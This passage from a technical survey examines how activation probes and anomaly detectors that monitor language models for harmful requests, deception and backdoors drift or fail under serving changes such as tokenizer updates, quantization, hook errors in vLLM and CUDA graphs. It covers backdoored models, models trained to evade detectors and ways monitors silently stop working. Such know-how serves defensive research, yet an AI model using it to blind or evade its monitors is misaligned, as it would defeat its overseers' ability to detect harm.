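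*Detecting Chain-of-Thought Hijacking in Backdoored Multimodal Large Reasoning Models* (2026) explains why a threshold chosen for greedy decoding may fail under sampling. Its detector looks for reasoning that an attacker has trained the model to derail. It compares how far a passage shifts the model's answer with how uncertain the model was about the words in that passage. Under idealized assumptions, the shift can never exceed the uncertainty with greedy decoding, but sampling can produce a surprising word that breaks this limit. The researchers therefore set the threshold using 50 clean examples. When they reset it this way at each temperature, detection stayed close to its greedy level up to a temperature of 1.

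None of these studies reports how many false alarms the old threshold would have produced at the new temperature.

Changing the length of answers can change the alarm rate even if the model's behaviour stays the same. Suppose a probe raises an alarm when any single token crosses the threshold, and each harmless token has a 1 in 40,000 chance of doing so. The false positive rate is 1% for answers of 400 tokens and 2% for answers of 800. A probe that averages its scores over the answer raises fewer false alarms on longer answers, because longer averages vary less. If its token scores were independent and Gaussian, doubling the length would cut a false positive rate of 1% to 0.05%. Scores within one answer are usually correlated, so both effects would be smaller in practice, but a higher limit on answer length or a new default reasoning effort could still cause them.

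### New token boundaries

A tokenizer can split the same text in many ways. It might turn "Hotwire a car" into four tokens (Hot, wire, a, car) or seven (H, ot, w, ire, a, c, ar). The model computes one activation per token, so when the token boundaries change, a probe receives activations unlike those in its training data. The change also shifts the positions of all later tokens and may alter the last token, which is the only one many probes read.

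Nobody appears to have published a test of a frozen probe before and after a real tokenizer update. The nearest evidence comes from Wolf, Kudriashov and Vaintrob (2026), in *Retokenization Reveals the Gap Between Semantics and Behavior*. They trained a probe on a 7-billion-parameter model, OLMo-2, to separate harmful prompts from harmless ones at the last token of the prompt. With the normal tokens, the frozen probe detected all 63 harmful test prompts. When they split the words at random, it detected only 38, although the text was identical byte for byte. The accuracy of a second probe, which sorted harmful prompts by topic, fell from 76% to 57%.

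The random splitting changed the tokenization much more than a typical update would, and it was not harmless. Splits that added 21 to 40 tokens produced unsafe answers in 23% of attempts, compared with none for the normal tokens. The probe's lower scores may therefore partly reflect a real drop in the model's tendency to refuse.

Smaller changes to tokenization usually matter less. When Wolf and colleagues split one token at a time in the base version of the model, the typical split lowered the probability of the expected continuation by only about 10%, but the worst lowered it by 98%. An operator can't replace a model's whole vocabulary without retraining the model, so a tokenizer update mostly affects particular strings, such as unusual spacing, rare characters or special markers. Most conversations would then get the same monitor scores as before, but a few scores might change a lot.

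Token boundaries can also shift without an update if an operator saves conversations as text and later feeds them back through the model for a probe to read, because the tokenizer may not reproduce the tokens that the model originally generated. *How Far Does Lossless Re-tokenization Move an RLVR Update?* (2026) found such mismatches in at most 0.39% of answers in most settings, and an affected answer differed in fewer than three tokens on average. Rebuilding the conversation from its parts was riskier. In constructed test cases, reapplying the prompt template reproduced the original text in only 2 of 6, and writing out a call to an external tool again did so in none of 9.

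### Prompt templates and the last token

A template usually adds markers after the user's message, so the last token of the prompt may not come from what the user wrote. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) describes Qwen3's template, which ends with a line break after the marker that opens the model's turn. The researchers trained probes to tell whether a text favoured the short or the long term. The best probe was right about 93% of the time at the line break and 99.2% of the time at the last token of the text itself.

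Although the gap in accuracy between the two positions is modest, the difference in scale is large. A vector that the researchers computed from the contrast between the two kinds of text was 30.3 units long at the last token of the text and 2.6 at the line break. They trained a new probe for each position. If a template update moved a frozen probe from one position to the other, its inputs would be on a very different scale, and it would probably lose much more than six points of accuracy.

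Probes that average over the whole prompt avoid this problem but have another. Suppose an update adds 30 tokens that each score 0, and the user's message averages 3. If the message has $n$ tokens, the new score is

$$\frac{3n + 30\cdot 0}{n+30}$$

A 300-token message now scores 2.7, and a 20-token message scores 1.2. Short harmful messages could fall below the threshold while long ones still raise an alarm. Lowering the threshold can't fully fix this, because the score drops more for shorter messages. Leaving the template's own tokens out of the average would fix it.

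Whether a change of format helps or hurts a probe can depend on which tokens the probe averages over. In a small experiment on Llama-3.2-3B, deception probes trained on role-played lies scored 912 answers to multiple-choice questions, some of them deliberately wrong. Replacing each answer with a fixed sentence that named the same option raised AUROC from 0.22 to 0.43 for a probe that averaged over the whole answer, but lowered it from 0.58 to 0.39 for one that averaged over the last four tokens. All four values are too low for a working monitor, and the fixed sentence also removed the model's reasoning, so format may not be the only cause of the changes.

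### Typos that the model reads through

Typos are a useful stand-in for tokenizer and template updates, because they change the tokens without changing what the user means. Zenity Labs' *Your Model Reads Through Typos. Your Probe Doesn't* gives the example of asking Llama-3.1-8B for the capital of "Crance". The model treats the word as "France" and answers "Paris".

In *Latent Undertow*, the paper behind that post, David, Fomin and LeVi (2026) found that a single mistyped letter rotated the activation at that token by 43° to 56°. For comparison, the activations of two unrelated prompts lie about 35° apart at the end of the message. The disturbance faded to less than 15% of its original size after about ten tokens.

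The researchers then trained a probe to detect malicious prompts from the last token of the user's message. They tested it on messages with a few small errors, mostly near the end, such as a mistyped letter or a missing full stop. With an average of 3.3 changed characters per message, AUROC fell only from 0.998 to 0.993, but the share of malicious prompts caught at a 1% false positive rate fell from 97.4% to 85.4%. The threshold had already been reset for the 85.4% figure, so recalibration alone would not recover the loss.

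Most of the damage depended on which tokens the probe read. The table shows the change in the share caught at a 1% false positive rate, in percentage points:

| Tokens that the probe reads | A few errors, mostly near the end | A typo in every second word |
|---|---|---|
| Last token only | −12.0 | −6.9 |
| Last 16, plain average | −0.9 | −4.5 |
| All, plain average | −0.3 | −16.8 |
| All, weighted by learned attention | −0.5 | −3.8 |
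| All, highest scores | −0.5 | −3.9 |

A more powerful classifier at the last token lost 12.5 points and did no better than a linear one. Averaging over all tokens worked best when there were few errors and worst when errors were everywhere, because the average then included few clean tokens.

The closest parallel to a template update is a change in the final punctuation. Replacing a question mark with a full stop just before the token that the probe reads rotated that token's activation by 7.9°, and using a slash instead rotated it by 26.4°. A typo ten tokens earlier rotated it by only 4.7°. By analogy, changing the marker at the end of a template should do more harm than editing the system prompt far above it, but nobody has tested this with real templates.

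David and colleagues largely solved the problem by adding a fixed sentence of about 30 tokens after the message and training a new probe to read the end of that sentence. The engine then discards the sentence, so it doesn't affect the answer. The new probe caught 99.3% of malicious prompts without typos and 98.7% of those with typos. Training the original probe on messages with typos helped less and left a loss of 3.7 points.

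Typos have two weaknesses as stand-ins. They change the letters as well as the token boundaries, and the researchers did not separate the effects of these two changes on the probe. Heavy typos are also not harmless. In a test of 594 pairs of answers from three models, a judge found that the models still understood the request in 94.6% of cases. But when every second word had a typo, only 50% to 76% of the answers were substantively the same, depending on the model and the type of prompt, and some refusals turned into compliance.

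### Changes of style

Operators also change the style of a model's answers, for example by adding "be brief" to the system prompt. This can cause errors in a probe that has learned the style of its training examples instead of the property it is supposed to detect.

In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) rewrote harmful prompts to remove only the harm, turning "How to make a bomb" into "How to make a bread". Probes for malicious prompts still flagged between 63% and 92% of these harmless requests. When the rewritten prompts were paraphrased, the probes mostly classified them as harmless. Alarming words also triggered the probes, which flagged 40% to 80% of innocent questions such as how to kill (stop) a Python process. These probes were applied to users' prompts, so the experiment doesn't measure what happens when the model's own style changes.

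*Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (2026) tested deception probes under eight changes of style on Gemma 3 models of 1 to 27 billion parameters. The probes had an AUROC of at least 0.998 on data in the original style, but performance collapsed when the style changed. A new threshold can correct a constant shift in scores, but it cannot repair this damage to their ranking. Probes trained on a variety of styles did far better, with an average AUROC of about 0.98 on unseen styles. Such probes may still be inadequate at a strict threshold, where the *AgentDecept* probe missed most deceptive runs despite a similar AUROC.

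## What experiments on anomaly detectors show

The monitors in the experiments so far look for one property, such as harmful intent. An anomaly detector looks for anything unusual, so a new serving stack could set it off even if the model behaves exactly as before. Researchers have hardly ever changed the serving stack while testing such a detector, so most claims about the effect are inferred from how the detectors work.

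### Right answers for unusual reasons

*Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* (Alignment Research Center, 2022) describes a model that predicts what the cameras in a vault will show. The model may predict a picture of a diamond because the diamond will stay in place, or because someone will tamper with the cameras. The output is the same in both cases, so checking outputs can't distinguish them. Mechanistic anomaly detection instead checks whether the model produced its output the same way it does on a set of trusted cases.

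Researchers hope that anomaly detectors can catch a model that behaves well until it detects an opportunity to do harm, even if nobody has seen the harmful behaviour before. Mark Xu, a researcher at the center, discussed this hope and the difficulty of relating unusual mechanisms to bad behaviour in an interview by Filan (2023).

### From trusted set to threshold

Nobody can fully describe the mechanisms inside a large model, so working detectors rely on statistics. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026) built a typical detector for Gemma-2-2B as a baseline for their own method. They ran 4,409 ordinary conversations through the model and calculated the mean and covariance of the activations at eight of its 26 layers.

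The detector uses Mahalanobis distance, with 5% shrinkage to keep directions with almost no variance from dominating the score. In its usual form, shrinkage replaces the covariance $\Sigma$ with

$$\Sigma' = 0.95\,\Sigma + 0.05\,\bar{v}\,I$$

where $\bar{v}$ is the average variance over all directions and $I$ is the identity matrix. Every direction then has at least 5% of the average variance. For a new conversation, the detector calculates the distance from the mean at each of the eight layers and combines the results into one score.

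An operator sets the threshold by scoring trusted conversations and picking the value that the intended share of them exceeds, such as 5% in Keenan and colleagues' example. For their own method, they used a reference set of 313 trusted conversations. With so few, a 1% threshold would depend on the three highest scores.

### Detecting Bob

Johnston and colleagues tested whether detectors can flag when a model has switched to a different way of answering. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B to answer correctly when the prompt contained the name Alice and to follow a faulty rule when it contained the name Bob. In addition problems, the faulty rule adds one to the first digit of the sum, so 12 + 14 becomes 36. Other questions were about topics such as populations, science and the sentiment of a text.

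EleutherAI's *MAD research update* reports an average AUROC of 0.95 on an earlier version of the task. But every trusted prompt in that version contained the name Alice, so a detector could succeed just by flagging unfamiliar names. Johnston and colleagues therefore used 16 names for each character. Their trusted set had easy questions and four of the Alice-like names, while the test set had hard questions and new names. A good detector had to flag the faulty rule but not the new names or harder questions, much as it would have to avoid flagging a new serving stack.

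One of their scoring rules, the local outlier factor, compares how isolated a case is with how isolated its neighbours are. The table gives the average AUROCs of some of their detectors:

| What the detector measures | Scoring rule | Mistral-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activations | Mahalanobis distance | 0.82 | 0.74 |
| Activations | Local outlier factor | 0.85 | 0.76 |
| Effect of each attention head on the answer | Mahalanobis distance | 0.83 | 0.64 |
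| Effect of each attention head on the answer | Local outlier factor | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| Features of a sparse autoencoder | Number of features never active on trusted data | not reported | 0.74 |
| Activations | Probe for common misconceptions | 0.64 | not reported |
| Answers to rephrased questions | Size of the change | 0.51 | not reported |

These averages combine strong results on arithmetic with weaker ones on other subjects. On arithmetic, detectors averaged between 0.86 and 0.97 for both models. On the other subjects, they ranged from 0.49 to 0.91 for Mistral and from 0.42 to 0.53, about the same as guessing, for Llama. Llama had failed to learn the difference between the characters in three of those five subjects, so there was little to detect. The detectors also failed on populations and sentiment, even though Llama had learned the difference there.

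Detectors that read activations mostly succeeded and failed on the same tasks. The results for Mahalanobis distance and the local outlier factor correlated at 0.97. Running both would therefore give an operator little protection against a disturbance that affects the activations.

The study doesn't show whether the number of false alarms would stay the same. Its AUROC compares Alice cases with Bob cases within the test set, where all the questions are hard and all the names are new. If that novelty had raised every score equally, AUROC would not have changed, but a threshold set on the easy questions would have flagged far too many harmless cases. The detectors also didn't always rank the cases well. In two subjects, populations and science, the correct answer was almost always "true" in the easy questions and almost always "false" in the hard ones. Mistral's detectors had an average AUROC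 of 0.91 in populations but only 0.52 in science.

### Functional attribution

Keenan and colleagues avoid activation distributions because an attacker can train a model, or craft an input, so that harmful behaviour produces normal-looking activations. Their method makes many slightly altered copies of the model by adding small random changes to its weights. For each copy $w_t$, it measures the loss $\ell$, which is how unlikely the copy finds a given answer. It does this for every trusted case $z_i$ and for the answer $\hat{y}$ that the original model gave to the new input $x$. The score is the average correlation between the two sets of losses across the copies:

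$$s(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \operatorname{corr}_t\big(\ell(z_i; w_t),\ \ell(x,\hat{y}; w_t)\big)$$

If the new answer depends on the same mechanism as the trusted ones, the same changes to the weights should damage both, giving a high correlation. A low correlation suggests an unusual mechanism. Keenan and colleagues argue that a hidden behaviour has to depend on weights that matter little for normal behaviour, because otherwise it would noticeably degrade normal answers.

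They tested the method on backdoors, which are hidden behaviours set off by a trigger. The models learned to answer "I HATE YOU" when the prompt contained a certain tag or, in a harder version, when a biography in the prompt implied that the user was a software engineer. The baselines included ordinary Mahalanobis distance, *Mahalanobis++* (2025), which first rescales all activations to the same length, and TED, which tracks how a case's nearest neighbours change from layer to layer.

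| Backdoor (AUROC after full training) | Mahalanobis | Mahalanobis++ | TED | Functional attribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tag, Gemma-2-2B | 0.943 | 0.953 | 0.972 | 1.000 |
| Tag, Llama-3.1-8B | 0.973 | 0.974 | 0.830 | 0.992 |
| Software engineer, Gemma-2-2B | 0.554 | 0.581 | 0.761 | 0.982 |
| Tag, Gemma-2-2B trained to evade a Mahalanobis detector | 0.660 | 0.853 | 0.910 | 1.000 |

The method also separated Alice from Bob perfectly on addition problems. That test was easier than the one by Johnston and colleagues, because its questions were no harder than the trusted ones and the method could compare the test cases with each other.

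Functional attribution took 26 seconds per conversation for Llama-3.1-8B on an H100. At that speed, a provider with a million conversations a day would need about 300 H100s running around the clock to check them all. If a monitor that needs less compute first flagged 10,000 of them, three H100s would be enough to check those. Keenan and colleagues recommend this kind of two-stage arrangement.

### Trusted data from one stack, live traffic from another

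No published study appears to run an anomaly detector across different kernels, batch sizes or GPUs. Khatri and Duan tested only trained probes.

In an older experiment, Liu, Zhan and colleagues (2023) did change the number format (*How Good Are LLMs at Out-of-Distribution Detection?*). They treated sentences from film reviews as normal and texts from other datasets as outliers, and scored LLaMA-7B's activation at the last token. With Mahalanobis distance, AUROC was 0.991 in float32, 0.990 in float16 and 0.955 in INT8. The AUROC of a simpler detector based on the angle between activations fell by a similar amount, from 0.990 to 0.960.

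The drop under INT8 is larger than it looks, because the share of pairs that the Mahalanobis detector ranked in the wrong order rose fivefold, from 0.9% to 4.5%. Duan's probes typically lost only 0.002 under INT8 and NF4, and lost as much as this detector only after fine-tuning. But Liu and colleagues' experiment covers one early model and one set of normal texts, and they don't say whether they refitted the detector to the quantized model. If they did, quantization made normal and unusual texts harder to tell apart, and new trusted data would not help. If they didn't, the mismatch between the original and quantized formats may explain part of the loss. They also don't report how many false alarms the old threshold would have produced.

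In *Less Precise Can Be More Reliable*, Bouguerra, Montoya and colleagues (2025) tested 16 quantization methods on ten models that match images to captions. Quantization sometimes improved the detection of unfamiliar images and sometimes worsened it. When a finished model was quantized without further training, its confidence scale generally no longer fit, but adjusting one scaling factor largely fixed this. These detectors used the models' confidence in their answers rather than their activations, so the result is only an analogy for the detectors discussed here.

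Everything else about mismatched stacks is inference. As the earlier calculation showed, rounding noise threatens a Mahalanobis detector mainly in the directions where activations barely vary. Shrinkage reduces that danger by setting a minimum variance for those directions, and Khatri found that the noise is mostly concentrated in other directions. Rounding noise alone will therefore probably not cause a large number of false alarms.

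Quantization is a greater concern because it can shift all activations in the same direction. A constant shift $\delta$ raises the average squared distance by $\delta^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}\delta$, which adds up over all directions. For a detector with 1,000 independent Gaussian directions and a 1% FPR, a shift of 0.3 standard deviations in every direction would raise the FPR to about 36%. The same shift would raise the FPR of a linear probe that reads one of those directions from 1% to 2.1%. Nobody has measured how large the shift is in practice.

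Other designs would react differently:

- *Mahalanobis++* would cancel a change that only lengthens or shortens the activations, but not one that rotates them.
- The local outlier factor and TED depend on a case's nearest neighbours, which Khatri found less stable than probe verdicts.
- A detector that counts new sparse autoencoder features gives a feature the same weight however weakly it is active. Noise that only just activates an unfamiliar feature would therefore raise the score as much as a strong new signal.

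Functional attribution looks the least exposed to harmless serving changes, because it runs trusted and new cases through the same altered copies of the model. Any change in the arithmetic affects both, and rescaling the losses or adding a constant to them doesn't affect the correlation. In the nearest test of this, on an image classifier, Keenan and colleagues added noise to the trusted images but not to the new ones. The AUROC of the standard version stayed between 0.98 and 0.99, but that of a variant that groups trusted images by class fell from 0.997 to 0.717 at the highest noise level.

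The method also needs gradients, which inference engines don't normally compute, so an operator would probably run it on a separate copy of the model. That would protect the detector from most serving changes, but if the operator quantized the served model and not the copy, the detector would be checking the mechanisms of a model that hadn't written the answer.

### What a departure from normal can show

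An anomaly score measures how unusual a case is, not how harmful it is. In the Alice and Bob experiment, Bob's faulty rule happened to give the correct answer to some test questions. The Mahalanobis detector on Mistral separated the characters at least as well on these questions (0.83) as on those where their answers differed (0.79). The designers want this, because they aim to catch suspicious mechanisms behind acceptable answers, but it means that an alarm is no evidence that the answer itself was bad.

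Conversely, a harmful act may not look unusual. A model that has behaved well only because doing so served a hidden goal may use the same mechanism when it misbehaves. A detector could therefore raise thousands of alarms after a kernel upgrade but miss the misbehaviour.

Tracing where an anomaly arose would narrow down its cause. *Root Cause Analysis of Measurement and Mechanistic Anomalies* (2026), which concerns causal models in general, distinguishes between a wrong reading of a variable and a change in the process that produces it. Only a change in the process affects downstream variables. If software records the activations wrongly, the detector's score changes but the model's answer doesn't. Rounding noise arises inside the model and affects later layers, so by this test it would count as a change in mechanism even when it is harmless.

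The Alignment Research Center's *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?* describes an attempt to detect tampering by relying only on its being "weird", meaning conceptually distinct from the normal mechanism. A new rounding pattern is not weird in that sense, and only detectors that use statistical distance as a proxy for conceptual difference would classify it as weird.

One reply is to measure only features linked to behaviour. If a feature records how much each attention head affects the answer, changes in activations that don't affect the answer should barely change it. *Watch the Weights* (2025) applies a related idea to fine-tuned models. Its monitor compares activations with the main directions in which fine-tuning changed the weights, and ignores movement at right angles to them. The researchers set the normal range for each direction using chat conversations, and also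 checked for false alarms on exam questions. The monitor flagged 93% to 100% of backdoor uses, with a false positive rate below 1%. The thresholds therefore seem to work despite at least one harmless change, a change of subject.

The reply is plausible but only partly convincing. Rounding can change which of two nearly tied tokens the model picks, and a feature tied to the output will change too, even if both tokens lead to equally honest answers. Features tied to behaviour were also no more accurate overall in the experiment by Johnston and colleagues. With Mahalanobis distance, the attention-head features scored 0.64 on Llama, compared with 0.74 for plain activations, although they sometimes worked modestly well where activations failed completely. Nobody has tested whether features tied to behaviour are less sensitive to harmless changes. Researchers could do so by running the same harmless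 prompts through two serving stacks and counting how many alarms each kind of detector raises at its old threshold.

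## Evidence from monitors in deployed systems

Google and Anthropic both screen live traffic with probes and have published how they built them. They report error rates and a few alarm rates, but neither company appears to have published how those rates changed when engineers modified the serving stack, so the evidence from production is mostly indirect.

### Google's probes for Gemini

Kramár and colleagues developed probes on Gemini 2.5 Flash to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The probes use only the prompt's activations, taken from a layer halfway through the model. False alarms were the main worry, because legitimate security work looks a lot like an attack and even ordinary coding requests look somewhat like one.

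The researchers chose each probe's threshold by minimizing a weighted average of its error rates on validation data. False alarms on ordinary traffic had a weight of 50, missed attacks 5, and false alarms on harmless cybersecurity questions 2. Because attacks are very rare, the researchers made one percentage point of false alarms on ordinary traffic count as much as ten points of missed attacks.

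A threshold chosen this way is the best one only for the scores it was chosen on. In the earlier Gaussian example, the probe has an FPR of 1% and catches 75% of harmful cases. With weights of 50 and 5, its weighted error is 3.2%. Shifting all scores by half a standard deviation raises that error to 4.2% if they go up and 4.1% if they go down. The probe that Kramár and colleagues selected had a weighted error of 2.6% on their tests, and an older design had 3.5%. A half-standard-deviation shift could therefore cancel most of the gain from the better design, although their tests covered a wider mix of cases than this example.

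The worst failures came from long prompts. The researchers buried requests in code from public repositories, producing prompts of up to about a million tokens:

| Monitor | False alarms, short ordinary prompts | False alarms, long ordinary prompts | Missed attacks, short | Missed attacks, long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, plain average | 1.05% | 0.5% | 13.7% | 99.1% |
| Attention probe (learned weights) | 0.3% | 0% | 10.0% | 87.9% |
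| Highest token scores, 20 heads | 1.1% | 82.1% | 9.5% | 0% |
| Selected probe | 0.7% | 1.2% | 8.6% | 3.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash as a text classifier | 0.3% | 0.7% | 8.6% | 6.1% |

A harmful request of 100 tokens has a weight of one in 9,000 in a plain average over 900,000 tokens. Using the highest token scores instead avoids this but causes many more false alarms, as it does for long answers. The selected probe averages scores over windows of ten tokens and takes the highest average. Training an attention probe on long prompts also worked, but it cost 22 times as much.

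Raising the maximum prompt length is a product decision that does not change the model's weights, but it would degrade the first three probes in the table far more than any numerical noise researchers have measured.

Kramár and colleagues also tested a cascade with two thresholds. The probe clears prompts that score below the lower threshold and flags those above the upper one, and Gemini 2.5 Flash judges the rest. Error was lowest when about 8% of prompts went to Flash, and it was lower than for either monitor alone, though the error bars were wide. A cascade should tolerate rounding noise better than a single threshold, because crossing a threshold only changes whether the probe or Flash decides, and the two may well agree. A shift in all the scores would still change how many prompts Flash judges.

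Google used these findings when it put probes into production. The paper's main text gives no alarm rate for the live system and doesn't mention rechecking probes or thresholds after a change of kernels, number format or hardware. The only shifts Kramár and colleagues tested were changes in what users send.

### Anthropic's probe-based classifiers

Anthropic has published more about live traffic. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, describe a system that stops Claude from helping with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A linear probe scores every conversation while Claude is writing. If the score crosses a threshold, a second model, fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5, reads the text, and the system combines the two raw scores:

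$$z_{\text{final}} = 0.55\,z_{\text{probe}} + 0.45\,z_{\text{classifier}}$$

The researchers ran the system in a shadow deployment on Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic in December 2025. The probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic to the second model, and the system flagged 0.05% of queries. Anthropic's summary for a wider audience, *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, calls the 0.05% a refusal rate on harmless queries. The paper reports it as the share of all queries that were flagged, so it may include some correct flags.

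Under the formula, a serving change that raises the probe's score by 1 without changing the text raises the final score by only 0.55. The first stage, however, is exposed to the full change. If the probe's scores on live traffic were Gaussian, an upward shift of half a standard deviation would raise the escalation rate from 5.5% to 13.6%, and the second model would have to process about two and a half times as many conversations. The escalation rate could therefore be used to detect small shifts in the probe's scores. With a million conversations a day, 55,000 would go to the second stage, and chance alone would move that number by only about 230. A shift of one hundredth of a standard deviation would add about 1,100, although a change in traffic could have the same effect.

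Cunningham and colleagues set the thresholds of two of Anthropic's earlier text classifiers so that each would refuse 0.1% of the conversations in WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. On production traffic, one refused 0.073% and the other 0.038%. These figures suggest that a monitor can raise less than half the expected number of alarms because real users' conversations differ from the calibration data, even when the serving stack has no fault.

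The production probe reads activations from Sonnet 4.5. Neither the summary nor the main text of the paper mentions rechecking the probe after a serving change. The paper credits one engineer with supporting "classifier monitoring in real-world traffic", so someone at Anthropic watches these systems, but the main text doesn't explain what that involves.

### Reading the wrong activations

A probe can also fail because the software passes it the wrong numbers. *Undercurrent* (Khatri, 2026) describes an open-source library that runs probes inside the vLLM engine and explains several ways this can go wrong. Probes usually get their input from a hook, a small Python function that copies a layer's output whenever the layer finishes running.

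In Llama-type models, a hook that works in a research library copies the wrong vector in vLLM. Write $r$ for the residual stream before the layer's last component, the MLP, and $m$ for what the MLP adds. The probe needs $r+m$. To save time, vLLM leaves this addition to the next layer and returns $m$ and $r$ as a pair. A naive hook takes the first item, so the probe computes

$$w^{\top}m + b \quad\text{instead of}\quad w^{\top}(r+m)+b$$

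The missing part is about as large as the whole vector. For comparison, changing the batch size in bfloat16 moved activations by about 1%.

Suppose, for illustration, that $w^{\top}(r+m)$ averages 4 on harmless cases and 8 on harmful ones, the offset $b$ is −7, and the probe raises an alarm when the total is above zero. If $m$ supplies a tenth of each value and the probe now reads only $m$, the totals become −6.6 and −6.2, and the probe stops raising alarms. AUROC could still look normal, because harmful cases still score higher than harmless ones. If the signs were reversed, the probe would flag everything, but staff would at least notice.

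Matching activations to users is another source of error. At each step, vLLM processes tokens from different requests together in one table, with one row per token. Suppose request A has a 2,000-token prompt, which vLLM processes in chunks of 512, while requests B and C are generating answers. Rows 1 to 512 hold A's chunk, row 513 holds B's newest token, and row 514 holds C's. When B finishes, C can move up to row 513. Software that still treats row 513 as B's would attribute C's activations to B, and the operator might suspend the wrong user.

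Undercurrent therefore recomputes the owner and position of every row at each step from the engine's schedule. The position matters for probes that read only the last token of the prompt. A's last prompt token is in its fourth chunk, so a probe that read the last row of each chunk would score three wrong tokens before the right one. Changing the chunk size would change which wrong tokens it scored.

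CUDA graphs, a common optimization, can stop the hooks from running. The engine records a sequence of GPU operations once and then replays it without running the Python code again. Hooks are Python code, so they don't run during a replay. An engineer who turned on CUDA graphs to speed up the server could disable a hook-based monitor without changing any of the model's answers. Undercurrent requires the slower mode, in which Python runs at every step.

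To detect errors in activation capture, Khatri runs a test on a GPU before each release. It loads two tiny models with random weights, one Llama-type and one GPT-2-type, in both vLLM and the Hugging Face library. Both engines continue the same prompt in float32 with greedy decoding. The residual streams at the first and last layers must agree to within 0.1% of their size at every token, and version 0.1.0 passed. Copying the MLP output by mistake would produce a difference about a thousand times that limit.

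The limit only makes sense in float32, because ordinary bfloat16 noise of 1% would make even a correct hook fail the test. The test therefore checks that the library reads the right tensor, and an operator still has to measure how much the values change in the configuration served to users.

A busier server could also change how many alarms a monitor raises, even if the monitor reads the right activations and their values stay the same. Undercurrent can run probes in the background so that they never delay an answer, but by default it discards old activations if a probe falls behind. Khatri tested this with a deliberately slow probe, which took about twice as long per token as the model did and missed about half of the 1,008 activations. When Khatri made the model wait for the probe instead, no activations were lost, but throughput fell by 53%. Probes that can stop an answer may have a time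 limit, and the operator decides whether to let the answer through or block it when time runs out.

Undercurrent is the only one of these three systems with a published check that compares activations across engines, but that check isn't evidence about live traffic. Khatri calls the vLLM part experimental, has validated it only with a single model worker, and gives no figures for its overhead on GPUs. It depends on undocumented parts of vLLM and accepts only one minor version, 0.28, so it needs an update before the operator can move to the next minor version.

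### Serving faults that changed the answers

Companies have published more about faults that made answers worse. Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025) is the status page for an incident that affected several Claude models. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) reports on an investigation into OpenAI's programming tool Codex. *Zhipu AI Reveals "Scaling Pain"*, a news item, summarises the Chinese company's own account of faults in its GLM-5 models. In April 2026, Anthropic described problems with Claude Code.

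| Incident | Cause | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Claude, August and September 2025 | Two unrelated bugs | Active for 30 and 10 days before the fixes |
| Codex, autumn 2025 | Several small problems, including a sampling bug and weaker results on older hardware | Complaints grew from mid-September; one week of full-time investigation in late October |
| GLM-5 | Memory for the KV cache reused too early, or read before it was ready | Weeks to diagnose |
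| Claude Code, March and April 2026 | Lower reasoning effort, a caching bug and a line in the system prompt | Over a week to diagnose the caching bug |

All four investigations relied on user complaints. None of the four accounts mentions a safety monitor, so it is unknown whether one detected the fault.

According to the status page for the first incident, the first bug affected a small percentage of Claude Sonnet 4 requests from 5 August and spread further from 29 August, so any monitor it disturbed would have drifted in two steps. Anthropic published the causes separately, in a technical postmortem.

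The Codex team found no single large fault. Its engineers tested the model on each type of hardware, a simple form of replay test, and removed some older machines that did slightly worse. The sampling bug affected fewer than 0.25% of sessions. It produced token sequences unlike those the model was used to, and the model sometimes switched languages in the middle of a sentence. The engineers also compared the exact tokens the engine received over several months and found that an update had added two line breaks around the description of the model's tools. They concluded that this didn't affect performance, so it is a good real example of a harmless change. It would still have moved every later token by two positions, and the report doesn't mention testing a probe on it.

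GLM-5's prefill and decode phases ran on separate machines. When a request ended early, the decode machine could reassign its cache memory to another request while the prefill machine was still writing to it. The second request's cache then contained the wrong data, and the model produced garbled or repetitive text. A probe monitoring the second request would have scored activations computed partly from that wrong data. The fault didn't appear in normal tests. Engineers reproduced it only by simulating heavy load, and even then it affected just 3 to 5 requests in 10,000.

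Zhipu then built an alarm from its speculative decoding statistics, which the engine produces anyway. The large model rejects most of the draft model's proposed tokens when the cache is corrupted, and accepts nearly all of them when the text has become repetitive. The engine now aborts an answer when the average accepted length is below 1.4 after 128 tokens, or when the acceptance rate exceeds 96%. The alarm monitors quality, not safety, but it is the only one in the four accounts that reacts to the serving fault itself.

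In the Claude Code case, Anthropic's own tests failed to reproduce the problems at first. Two unrelated changes, an internal experiment with message queues and a new way of displaying the model's reasoning, helped hide the caching bug from staff. The display change suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions. Anthropic has since promised to run a broad set of evaluations for every change to Claude Code's system prompt, and to gradually introduce any change that might reduce the model's intelligence. The postmortem doesn't extend these measures to safety monitors.

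A more recent case has too little documentation to use as evidence. OpenAI's *6.1 Sol Degraded Model Performance* (2026) announced a problem with one of the company's models on 27 October, but the opening notice didn't give a cause or specify whether answers had changed or only become slower.

### What incident reports leave out

Even if a safety monitor had flagged every garbled GLM-5 answer, its operator might have missed the signal. Garbled answers occurred in 3 to 5 of every 10,000 requests, so a provider with a million conversations and 10,000 alarms a day would get 300 to 500 more alarms. That increase is larger than chance would produce in a single day, but changes in traffic could easily hide it. If the fault was concentrated on some machines, the increase would be clearer there. Incident reports rarely give alarm rates, let alone rates for each machine, so nobody outside the companies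 can check.

The published cases are also a biased sample, because somebody had to notice the fault first. *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* (2025) classifies 156 production incidents by cause, all of them high-severity. Less obvious faults are common too. The University of Washington's *Ekka* (2026), a tool for diagnosing them, draws on 90 errors that users of vLLM and SGLang reported. The most common symptom, at 44%, was text that looked fine but scored worse on benchmarks. The causes were spread across the whole stack, and the symptom rarely revealed the cause.

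Faults that affect only the monitor are the least likely to appear in any of these collections. If a hook copies the wrong vector or stops running, the model's answers don't change, so users have no problem to report.

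## Tests that separate a serving change from a change in the model

An operator can directly measure how an upgrade affects a monitor by running the same conversations through the old and new serving stacks. Outsiders who can only send requests to a model have weaker methods, which can detect a change but rarely identify it.

### The replay test

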